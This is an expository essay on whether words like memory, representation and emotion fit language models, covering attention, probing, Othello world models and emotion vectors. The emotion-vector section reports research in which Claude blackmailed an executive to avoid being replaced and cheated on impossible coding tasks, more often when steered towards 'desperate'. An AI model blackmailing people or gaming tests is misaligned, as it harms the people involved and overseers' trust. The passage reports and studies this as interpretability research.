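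The context window is the stretch of text that a model can process at one time. For every token in it, each attention module computes two lists of numbers: a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. Software caches these lists so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new word. Some researchers also use the terms "keys" and "values" to describe facts stored in feed-forward layers, but those keys and values are part of the weights and stay the same for every text.

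The cache depends on two of the other kinds of memory, the text and the weights. If software deletes the keys and values but keeps the text, the model can compute them again. If the text is gone too, they can't be recovered this way. Whether the cache counts as a separate memory therefore depends on whether one means the information or the physical record.

External files are closer to a diary. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent with a folder of text files, two of them named after Tulving's episodic and semantic memory. After each reset, the agent receives the whole semantic file but only a one-line summary of each episodic entry. The agent decides what to write in the files, so a bad entry can mislead it in every later session. The files therefore include a warning against recording details that will soon be out of date.

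Without such files, a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls such models "natively stateless". H.M. got better at tracing the star with practice, but such a model would begin each session with the same skills as before, however many times it had done the task.

### Attention as associative recall

Associative recall means finding a stored item from part of it or from something similar, as when a few notes bring back a song. In 1982 John Hopfield described a simple network that can do this. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), the network compares a damaged pattern of 1s and −1s with every stored pattern, adds up the stored patterns, each weighted by how well it matches, and keeps only the signs of the result.

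Poor matches also contribute to the sum, so the network gets confused when it stores too many patterns. For random patterns with 1,000 entries, the limit is about 138, even if one allows small errors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, proposed a version whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of entries. It updates a query ξ by the rule

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ).

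The columns of X are the stored patterns, and Xᵀξ scores how well each one matches the query. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The number β determines how strongly the best match dominates.

Suppose that a memory contains the patterns (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2), and that the query is (2, 1, 1, 0), a distorted copy of the first. With β = ½, the update goes as follows:

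- The first pattern scores 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6, and the second scores 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2.
- Multiplying by β gives 3 and 1.
- Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, the weights are 20.1/22.8 = 0.88 and 2.7/22.8 = 0.12.
- The new pattern is 0.88 × (2, 2, 0, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 0, 2, 2) = (1.76, 1.76, 0.24, 0.24).

The result is closer to the first pattern than the query was. If β is 2, the weights become 0.9997 and 0.0003, and one step recovers the first pattern almost exactly. But if two stored patterns match the query equally well, and better than all the others, the rule returns roughly their average.

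Attention does nearly the same calculation. The patterns are the keys, and β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which is ½ for four entries. The main difference is that attention adds up the values instead of the keys. For example, a model might read "Ana lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Rome" and then have to complete "Ana's city is". If the two patterns above are the keys for "Oslo" and "Rome", and their values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), attention returns (8.8, 1.2), which comes mostly from "Oslo".

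The two calculations match exactly only under certain conditions. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) specifies a single attention unit, or head, and projection matrices that leave their inputs unchanged. Real transformers have many heads and learn separate matrices for queries, keys and values. A head therefore usually returns something the model has computed from a stored pattern, rather than the pattern itself.

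Ramsauer and colleagues found that many attention heads average over tokens instead of picking out a single one. Heads in the first layers mostly average over all the tokens, while those in later layers tend to average over groups of them. Such an average contains information about earlier text, but few people would call computing it "remembering". The word fits best when one key matches the query much better than the rest.

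The comparison was still useful. Ramsauer and colleagues used their rule to build new network layers, which beat the best previous results in three of four tests of one kind of classification problem. They could do this because associative memory, unlike the everyday concept of memory, has a precise mathematical definition.

### Whether the shared word has misled researchers

Recent surveys often complain about the word "memory". Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Memory for Large Language Models* that it is "often used ambiguously". Zhang and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a document that a search program finds for a model is external memory or part of the context. They say such confusion has led to experiments that others can't reproduce or compare.

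The surveys disagree about how to classify the keys and values. Zhang and colleagues count them as contextual memory. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in a survey also called *Learning to Remember*, group them with the weights. Zhoubian and colleagues treat them as short-term memory and leave ordinary trained weights out of their survey.

"Long-term" is just as unclear. Zhoubian and colleagues apply it to the running summary that the language model Mamba keeps of its input, because the summary can carry information across a very long text. Han and colleagues apply it to memory that outlasts the current conversation, which a running summary normally does not. Someone comparing two systems with "long-term memory" might therefore be comparing that summary with a file that lasts for years.

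Borrowing the divisions of human memory can also create false expectations. Psychologists usually estimate that people can hold about four items in working memory, and engineers often call the context window "working memory" too. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models scored close to the maximum on tests designed for people. To make one behave more like a person, the experimenters had to give it a store with only four entries. The limits of human working memory would therefore be a poor guide to what fits in a context window. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that most systems retrieve text from external files word for word, whereas people partly reconstruct what they remember.

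Engineers sometimes borrow the names for kinds of memory without the differences that made those names useful. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of CoALA, a widely used framework for designing agents. CoALA separates semantic from episodic memory but doesn't give them different update rules. A general fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while a record that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it is part of a pattern.

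Used more carefully, the distinction raises useful design questions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a program that handles returned goods. The program records each request, and after hundreds of them it might infer the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for a fast replacement. The designers must decide how many episodes justify a general rule and when the program should consult it. They might not ask these questions if they thought of memory as one large store.

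None of these surveys measured what the word has done to research. Each one also offers a new classification to clear up the confusion, which gives its writers a reason to stress it. The evidence suggests that using "memory" without saying which kind makes results harder to compare, but not that it has kept researchers from finding the mechanisms. Han and colleagues attribute many failures to putting different types of memory into a single store or summary. If they are right, researchers need more distinctions, and the history of research on human memory is a good source of them, as long as nobody assumes the same ones must hold in a machine.

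Buzsáki's objection applies most clearly when something goes wrong. Suppose an assistant sends a parcel to a customer's old address. Saying that its memory failed doesn't identify the cause. The program may never have saved the new address, the search may have missed it, or the model may have overlooked it in the middle of a long text. These faults need different repairs, and an engineer can tell them apart by checking first whether the new address was saved and then whether it was in the text that reached the model.

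## Representation: what a probe does and does not show

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any set of activations inside a network. Every network has representations in that sense, so researchers don't need an experiment to find them. But they also use the word in a stronger sense, to explain what a network does. Suppose a language model is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell, but names the doctor when "she" is changed to "he". Someone might explain this by saying the model represents the doctor as male. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this example to argue that such explanations need a stricter concept that researchers can test. She takes the conditions for it from the philosophy of cognitive science.

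### Three conditions and how to test them

In 2023, Harding proposed three conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The system must use that information to do its task. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong, as a map is when it shows a bridge that does not exist. On the usual view, smoke cannot misrepresent a fire. Harding offered these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a definition, because philosophers still disagree about the details.

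Probes test whether the activations carry information. If Z is a property of the input and h stands for the activations, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly for a large network, but it is never greater than a probe's expected loss, which measures how badly the probe predicts the property. Suppose half the sentences in a collection have a singular subject and half a plural one, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The activations therefore carry at least about 0.85 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural. They may carry more, so a probe's failure does not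 show that the information is missing.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, an experimenter removes it and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing the information about singular and plural changes these to 50 and 50, the model was probably using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its answer may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

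The experimenter also has to leave everything else in place, which is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. An edit meant to remove information about whether the subject is singular or plural might also damage information about which words belong together, and the experimenter would then draw the wrong conclusion. Harding suggests training probes for these other properties and checking that their readings hardly change. But nobody can train a probe for every property, so researchers have to choose the ones likely to matter. It is also hard to know whether an edit has removed all the information it was meant to remove. One common method removes the direction that a linear probe uses, trains another linear probe, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Its developers found that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards.

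Harding's test for error works the other way round, by correcting a suspected error and checking whether the model's performance improves. Suppose that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, and leaves other properties alone. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word. If the probability does not rise, the explanation is probably wrong.

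### What brain scientists mean by "representation"

Neuroscientists used the word "representation" long before anyone applied it to language models. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed researchers on how they use it. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. A total of 736 people completed it. Favela and Machery excluded some, such as those who could not say what the study had been about, and analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

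Each participant read four short accounts of experiments on the brain's response to pictures. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the response represented the picture, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it. For three of the accounts, different participants read different versions.

| Scenario | Effect on the use of "represents" |
|---|---|
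| Either a single neuron or a whole brain area responds to faces | Made very little difference |
| The area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces, but there was no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| The area's response merely goes with faces, or also plays a part in a larger network | No effect found |
| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

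A large majority in every discipline said that cognition involves representations. Yet neuroscientists and psychologists did not, on average, agree in any scenario that the brain's response represented the picture. Their answers clustered near the middle of the scale rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement. They were much more willing to say that the brain responded to the picture, processed it or carried information about it.

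Favela and Machery predicted that scientists would be willing to say that the brain misrepresents things, since nearly all philosophers who write about representation require that misrepresentation be possible. In the survey, scientists were more reluctant to say this than philosophers were. But a single response to a house is a weak example of an error, and many scientists may have treated it as noise. The result for function is more surprising. If a representation has to be something the brain uses, telling participants about a larger network should have made them more confident, but it made no measurable difference.

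The survey suggests that many researchers have no settled view of what makes brain activity a representation. Favela and Machery think this could do real harm. For example, brain areas that control movement sometimes become active when people think about concepts. Some neuroscientists take this to mean that these areas help represent the concepts, and others reply that the activity is incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can settle the matter without a clearer account of representation.

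They consider two remedies and do not choose between them. Scientists could reform the concept by specifying how a representation must depend on what it represents and how the brain must use it. This would be explication in Carnap's sense, which Harding's tests attempt for language models. Scientists could instead eliminate the concept, as chemists did with phlogiston, and describe the brain only in terms of causes and information. The answers show that neuroscientists are comfortable with such descriptions, but most would probably not want to give up a word they use so widely.

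Andrew Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, objects that neither remedy follows from the results. The survey asked people to classify brain activity as representation or not, but scientific concepts have uses besides classification. Engineers have modelled traffic with the mathematics of fluids without believing that traffic is a fluid, and researchers have studied misinformation with methods developed for viruses. Asking those researchers whether misinformation "is a virus" would tell us little about why the comparison helps. Richmond would rather test what scientists can predict or explain once they describe something as a representation. He also suggests that some participants may have answered cautiously because they knew that philosophers are particular about the word.

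This criticism of the survey is fair, but the comparison with traffic is limited because neuroscientists often report having discovered what a group of neurons represents, and nobody reports having discovered that traffic is a fluid. Someone who reports such a discovery needs to know what would count as being wrong about it.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, accept that the word "representation" is ambiguous but argue that it has to be for now. In their view, neuroscientists use it to explain how the brain perceives, remembers and decides, and nobody yet knows what a successful explanation will look like. Such an explanation may involve single neurons, whole networks or patterns that change over time. A precise definition would rule out some of these before anyone had studied them. There is some precedent for working without one, since geneticists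 worked for decades with a concept of the gene that left its physical nature open.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa use the retina to illustrate the purpose of the word "representation". People who press on their closed eyes see patches of light, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. The activity of these neurons carries information about both, but scientists say that the neurons represent light, because only the response to light plays a part in seeing. In this case at least, scientists seem to take function into account, regardless of their answers in the survey.

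A commenter on the essay asked how scientists will recognize success if they cannot yet say what they are looking for. The commenter also argued that correlations between neurons and stimuli, however many, cannot settle what the neural activity means. The retina supports this second point because it responds to pressure as well as light, and correlation alone does not show which of the two its activity represents. But the commenter concluded that neuroscience should do without the concept of representation, which does not follow, because scientists can also study what the rest of the brain does with the signal. The question about recognizing success is harder to answer. Tolerating ambiguity makes sense only if researchers also run experiments that could reduce it.

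### When the knowledge is in the probe

Networks are easier to experiment on than brains, but a successful probe can still mislead. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, describes the usual inference that if a probe predicts a property well, the network has learned information relevant to that property. But the probe is also trained, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned rather than what the network learned.

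Goedecke argues that a probe can reliably detect a concept in a network that doesn't know the concept. He can't recognize German verbs, but his brain responds to the letters when he looks at one. A mind-reader who knew German could combine these responses into a pattern that appears whenever Goedecke sees a German verb, and the pattern would be perfectly reliable even though Goedecke still wouldn't know what a German verb looks like. He compares this to claiming that an endless row of zeros contains all the prime numbers because someone who already knows the primes can pick out the zeros in those positions.

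The same could happen if someone used a network the size of GPT-4 as a probe for a very small language model. The small model might be unable to answer questions about what Bob thinks Anna knows, but the probe could compute the answers from traces of the text in the small model's activations. Goedecke advises trusting a probe less the more sophisticated it is.

Researchers prefer simple probes and check how much a probe can learn by itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed such a check, called a control task. Suppose a probe has learned to tell nouns from verbs. The experimenter then gives every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as a noun, and trains a second probe of the same kind on these labels. The second probe can learn them only by memorizing the label of each word. If it succeeds, the first probe could have memorized the real labels too, so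 the first probe's success is weak evidence about the network.

Another check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, the network's training did not produce what the probe found. Neither check shows that the network uses the information, so researchers still need steering or a similar intervention. Simple probes can also miss something that the network represents.

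### Black and white, or mine and yours

Experiments with the board game Othello illustrate all of these points. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing where the discs are and whose they are.

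In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, without a board or the rules. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorization alone does not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when they left out all the training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

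They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4 per cent at best, not much better than their 26.7 per cent on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes got the error rate down to 1.7 per cent. These probes could have computed the board themselves, but on the random network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves, their error rate was never below 25 per cent. This is a good answer to Goedecke's worry. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, apparently in an essentially non-linear form.

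A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the categories. They labelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their table gives these results for the best layer:

| Method | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest state of the square | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
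| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A toy network with two activations shows how this can happen. The first activation is 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Disc | Whose turn | Activations | Product |
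|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black's | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Black | White's | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| White | Black's | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| White | White's | (1, −1) | −1 |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read the first number. A linear probe for "black" multiplies the two numbers by weights a and b and adds the results. The two black discs score a + b and −a − b, which add up to zero, so both can be above the threshold only if the threshold is negative. The two white discs score b − a and a − b, which also add up to zero, so both can be below the threshold only if it is positive. No threshold can therefore separate black from white. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply the two numbers together, which always gives the correct colour. In this toy case, the linear probe fails only because of the categories the researcher chose.

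Both groups also changed the activations to test whether the network uses the encoded board to predict moves. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the non-linear probe classified one disc differently, then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors averaged 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the direction for "mine" or "yours" to reduce errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also make the network's moves fit a board with one disc erased, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

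These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses a record of the board, but they don't show which categories fit it best. On any turn, changing a black disc to white is the same as changing "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so an intervention designed with either pair of categories could succeed. The case for "mine" and "yours" rests on the much simpler probe and on how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that take information only from one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies, rising from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent, and points out that the rules make these categories natural, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, not on their colours.

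Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They are right that black and white seemed obvious only because people see those colours on the board. But "mine" and "yours" are everyday words too, so the researchers replaced one human category with another and did not need a new concept. The earlier description was not false, since a disc's colour can be worked out from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. It made a simple arrangement look complicated, which is a milder fault than naming something that does not exist.

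What a network represents may not always have a single natural description. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects, which depends on the square of the distance between them. If one neuron's activation equals the squared distance, a researcher could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Both descriptions fit every number in the network. One might be more convenient for explaining how the network calculates the force, but it would be odd to call the other mistaken.

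A category can also be missing from the researcher's list. Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found that the network tracks which discs the latest move flipped. When they removed this information for one disc, the network's moves mostly fitted a board on which that disc had not been flipped. Measured against that board, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per position, a weaker effect than directly changing the network's representation of the board had.

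The network's representation of the board also does not explain everything the network does. From about halfway through a game, the right moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, and this becomes more common towards the end. By then, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be using a shortcut. It still uses its representation of the board, because changing this representation late in the game changes the moves as expected. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that the network first updates the board and then predicts moves from it. That describes much of the game well but seems too simple for the end.

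The basic finding has held up in other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and used a different method to avoid what it describes as weaknesses in the earlier probing studies. It claims more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. Othello is still an unusually favourable case, because the researchers knew exactly what the board looked like at every move. For most of what a language model processes, nobody has such a complete list of the facts to compare with its activations.

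### When a network's state counts as mistaken

A representation must be able to be wrong, and information alone does not explain how. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Information in this sense cannot be false, so explaining error requires specifying what a state is supposed to indicate as well as what it does indicate.

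In Othello, the moves played so far determine the true board, so we can compare the network's representation with it. Suppose a probe classifies a disc as "mine" when it is "yours". The network may misrepresent the disc, the probe may have decoded the activations incorrectly, or the network may not track that disc at all. Harding's test can help distinguish these possibilities. If editing the activations to set the disc to its correct value removes illegal moves from the network's predictions, the activations were misrepresenting the disc.

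The probes become less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network has trouble computing the board then or no longer needs all of it. If the network predicts the right moves without relying on its value for a disc, a wrong value does no harm and is not a misrepresentation by Harding's test.

Experimenters can also produce an error deliberately. When Li and colleagues altered the board state inside the network, it no longer matched the moves played, and the network predicted moves that fitted the altered board. Undoing the change would restore the correct predictions. This shows that the state can be wrong in Harding's sense.

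The right standard is less clear for a language model. Harding deliberately makes representation relative to a task that the researcher specifies, such as judging grammar, but the same model may have been trained first to predict text and later to give helpful answers. Suppose that most of its training text repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and that one of the model's states marks this statement as true. That state is correct if the task is to predict the text, because it helps the model do so, but mistaken if the task is to answer questions about the brain. Researchers who train truth probes have to choose between these standards whenever a common belief is false.

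*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its list of conditions for representation. It argues that calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, so we can identify representations without asking whether they could be in error. In practice this may make little difference, since a state that usually matches the world and guides the output will misguide the output when it doesn't match. But a researcher who wants to explain a particular failure still has to say what the state misrepresented.

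It can be impossible to decide which property a state represents if two properties always occur together. Suppose every photograph of a boat in a network's training set also shows water, and one of the network's states becomes active for an empty lake. The state is wrong about the lake if it represents boats, but right if it represents water. Harding accepts that in some cases like this there may be no fact about which property the network represents. A photograph of a boat on a trailer, with no water in sight, would help if the state didn't respond to it. If the state did respond, someone could say that it represents "boat or water" and has never made a mistake. The brain area in the survey raises the same difficulty. When it responded to a house, it may have misrepresented the house as a face, or it may never have represented only faces.

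## Emotion words and the danger of naming a pattern

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) thought that artificial intelligence researchers were misleading themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, the name describes what the loop is supposed to do, but is easy to mistake for evidence that the loop does it. McDermott wrote that such a programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question".

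McDermott's remedy was to replace the name with a meaningless symbol, such as G0034, and see whether anyone would still think the loop understood something. One kind of program he criticized recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking an item called HAPPINESS to another called STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay that retells the example, points out that the HAPPINESS item contains nothing except its English name. When McDermott renamed STATE-OF-MIND, the line became IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought "looks much more dubious". If HAPPINESS is also renamed, to G1072, the same line could just as easily record that a whale is a mammal.

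A routine that puts names in alphabetical order, for example, passes the test because it still does so if the programmer calls it G0034. The test therefore separates what a part of a program does from what its name suggests. Researchers can apply it to the labels they put on directions in a network.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through what the characters did and said.

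They then averaged the model's activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great because he has taken the painkiller Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. When the experimenters raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user still sounded happy. In other transcripts, the "surprised" vector rose when a user mentioned an attached contract that wasn't there, and the "desperate" vector rose when the model's output mentioned how much of its token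 allowance it had used. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an independent attempt to repeat part of the work, tested 12 emotional scenarios, and the expected emotion ranked first in nine.

The most striking results came from steering the model in two tests. In the first, a test for blackmail, the model plays Alex, an assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads emails revealing that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for this test because the final version recognized it so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In the second, the model had to write a program that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It could cheat by checking only a few of the numbers and using a formula that works only for evenly spaced lists.

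| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Each added change was only 5 per cent as large as a typical activation. Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. When it cheated on the adding task after being steered towards "desperate", nothing it wrote sounded desperate.

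If we rename the "desperate" vector G0047, every figure in the table stays the same, so the vector passes McDermott's test, which HAPPINESS failed. The name is also based on more than hope, because the vector came from stories about desperate characters. We could also predict from the name that desperation would make extreme actions more likely and calm would make them less likely.

Other results were harder to predict from the names. Steering towards "angry" raised the rate of blackmail at first and then lowered it, because the very angry model revealed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Human feelings can explain all this afterwards, but they could have explained the opposite results just as easily. A stricter version of McDermott's test would hide the labels and ask people to match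 each vector with an emotion word from its effects alone. If they did no better than chance, the words would add nothing to the numbers.

### Representing, working like and feeling

Someone who says that Claude was desperate could mean that it represented the concept of desperation, that it was in a state that works as desperation does in people, or that it felt desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that Claude represents the concept and that this representation affects its behavior. They state that their results do not imply that it feels anything.

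The researchers are less definite about whether the state works like a human emotion. They say the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on the model's internal emotion concepts. Their experiments on preferences support this. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering.

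But the emotion vectors differ from human emotion in important ways. Someone who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words and change when the text does. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to find a lasting emotional state. It performed well above chance on test dialogues like those it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion in them, so they did not trust it. They suggest that the model may instead retrieve the emotion from earlier text when it is needed. They consider it an open question whether this difference matters.

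The vectors also aren't specific to any one individual. The same "afraid" vector can be active when the model processes a frightened user, a frightened character in a story, or its own reply. A person can understand a friend's fear without being afraid, but a high reading on this vector does not show whose fear it concerns. Claude also lacks the heartbeat and hormones that accompany fear in people, and some theorists think emotions are fundamentally states of the body.

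So properties that occur together in people occur separately in the network, much as the different kinds of memory turned out to be separable. Using "functional emotion" only for the effect on behaviour is a reasonable way to split the concept, since the term then refers to just one of these properties. But readers can easily overlook "functional", and even with it the phrase suggests more similarity to human emotion than Sofroniew and colleagues found. "Emotion concept", the term in their title, is less likely to mislead in this way, because a system can have the concept of hunger without being hungry.

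### Factor analysis and reification

At the Vatican launch of a papal encyclical on AI in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that researchers find internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, quote the speech and argue that interpretability is prone to reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. They think the field often looks less like deep science than like the discredited part of intelligence testing.

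In the early twentieth century, the British psychologists Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt tried to measure intelligence with factor analysis. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would account for such correlations. Suppose that many people take three tests, and their scores have these correlations, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one:

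- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.72
- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.63
- arithmetic and puzzles: 0.56

If a single factor is responsible, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles fit perfectly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. This fit does not show that people have a certain amount of something in their heads, though calling the factor "intelligence" makes that conclusion tempting.

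But the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations could have arisen without a single ability behind all three tests. For example, vocabulary might draw on 81 of 100 small, unrelated skills, arithmetic on 64 and puzzles on 49, with each set picked at random. Vocabulary and arithmetic would then share about 52 skills. If every skill counts equally, their scores would have a correlation of 52 ÷ √(81 × 64), or 0.72. The other two correlations would be about 0.63 and 0.56, so the loadings would be the same as before.

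The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called Spearman and Burt's mistake reification in *The Mismeasure of Man*. Weatherby and colleagues add that almost any data will yield a factor, even data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. They also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's observation that in human affairs "everything is correlated with everything".

Parts of the emotion study are open to this criticism. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to their 171 vectors. The component that accounted for the most variation, 26 per cent, ran from fear and panic at one end to joy and optimism at the other. For the 45 emotions also rated in a study of people, it correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people found each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found this unsurprising and expect that a much simpler analysis of the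 emotion words themselves might show the same structure. They treat the result only as a check that the vectors make sense, though a reader might conclude from it that Claude has an inner scale of pleasure.

The method would also produce a vector for almost any word. If the model wrote 1,200 stories about left-handed characters, its average activations on those stories would differ somewhat from its average on all the others, and the difference would be a vector. So we learn very little from the existence of a "desperate" vector until we know what it does.

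The comparison with intelligence testing fails here because steering can test causes, while factor analysis only summarizes correlations. Spearman could not raise a person's intelligence by a fixed amount and see whether the vocabulary and puzzle scores went up. Researchers can do something like this in a network. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, the rate of blackmail more than tripled.

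As with the truth direction, steering doesn't show that the vector has the right name. A cup of coffee might raise someone's scores on all three tests without showing that the tests measure one ability. In stories about desperate people, urgency, high stakes and a lack of good options usually occur together, so the vector may be a mixture of these. Steering with the mixture would not show which of them leads to blackmail, or whether "desperate" is the best word for it. It would help to make separate vectors for urgency and for a lack of options, using stories about people who stay calm. Steering can also push a network into states that it never reaches by itself. The experiment includes some evidence against this worry, because the "desperate" vector was already more active without steering on versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail. That correlation was imperfect and came from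 six versions with 50 runs each.

### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Anthropic borrowed another term, "global workspace", this time from neuroscience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. You can say what you plan to buy for dinner but not how you keep your balance. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small amount of information widely available for speaking, reasoning and planning, while most of its processing remains automatic. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of this theory based on neurons.

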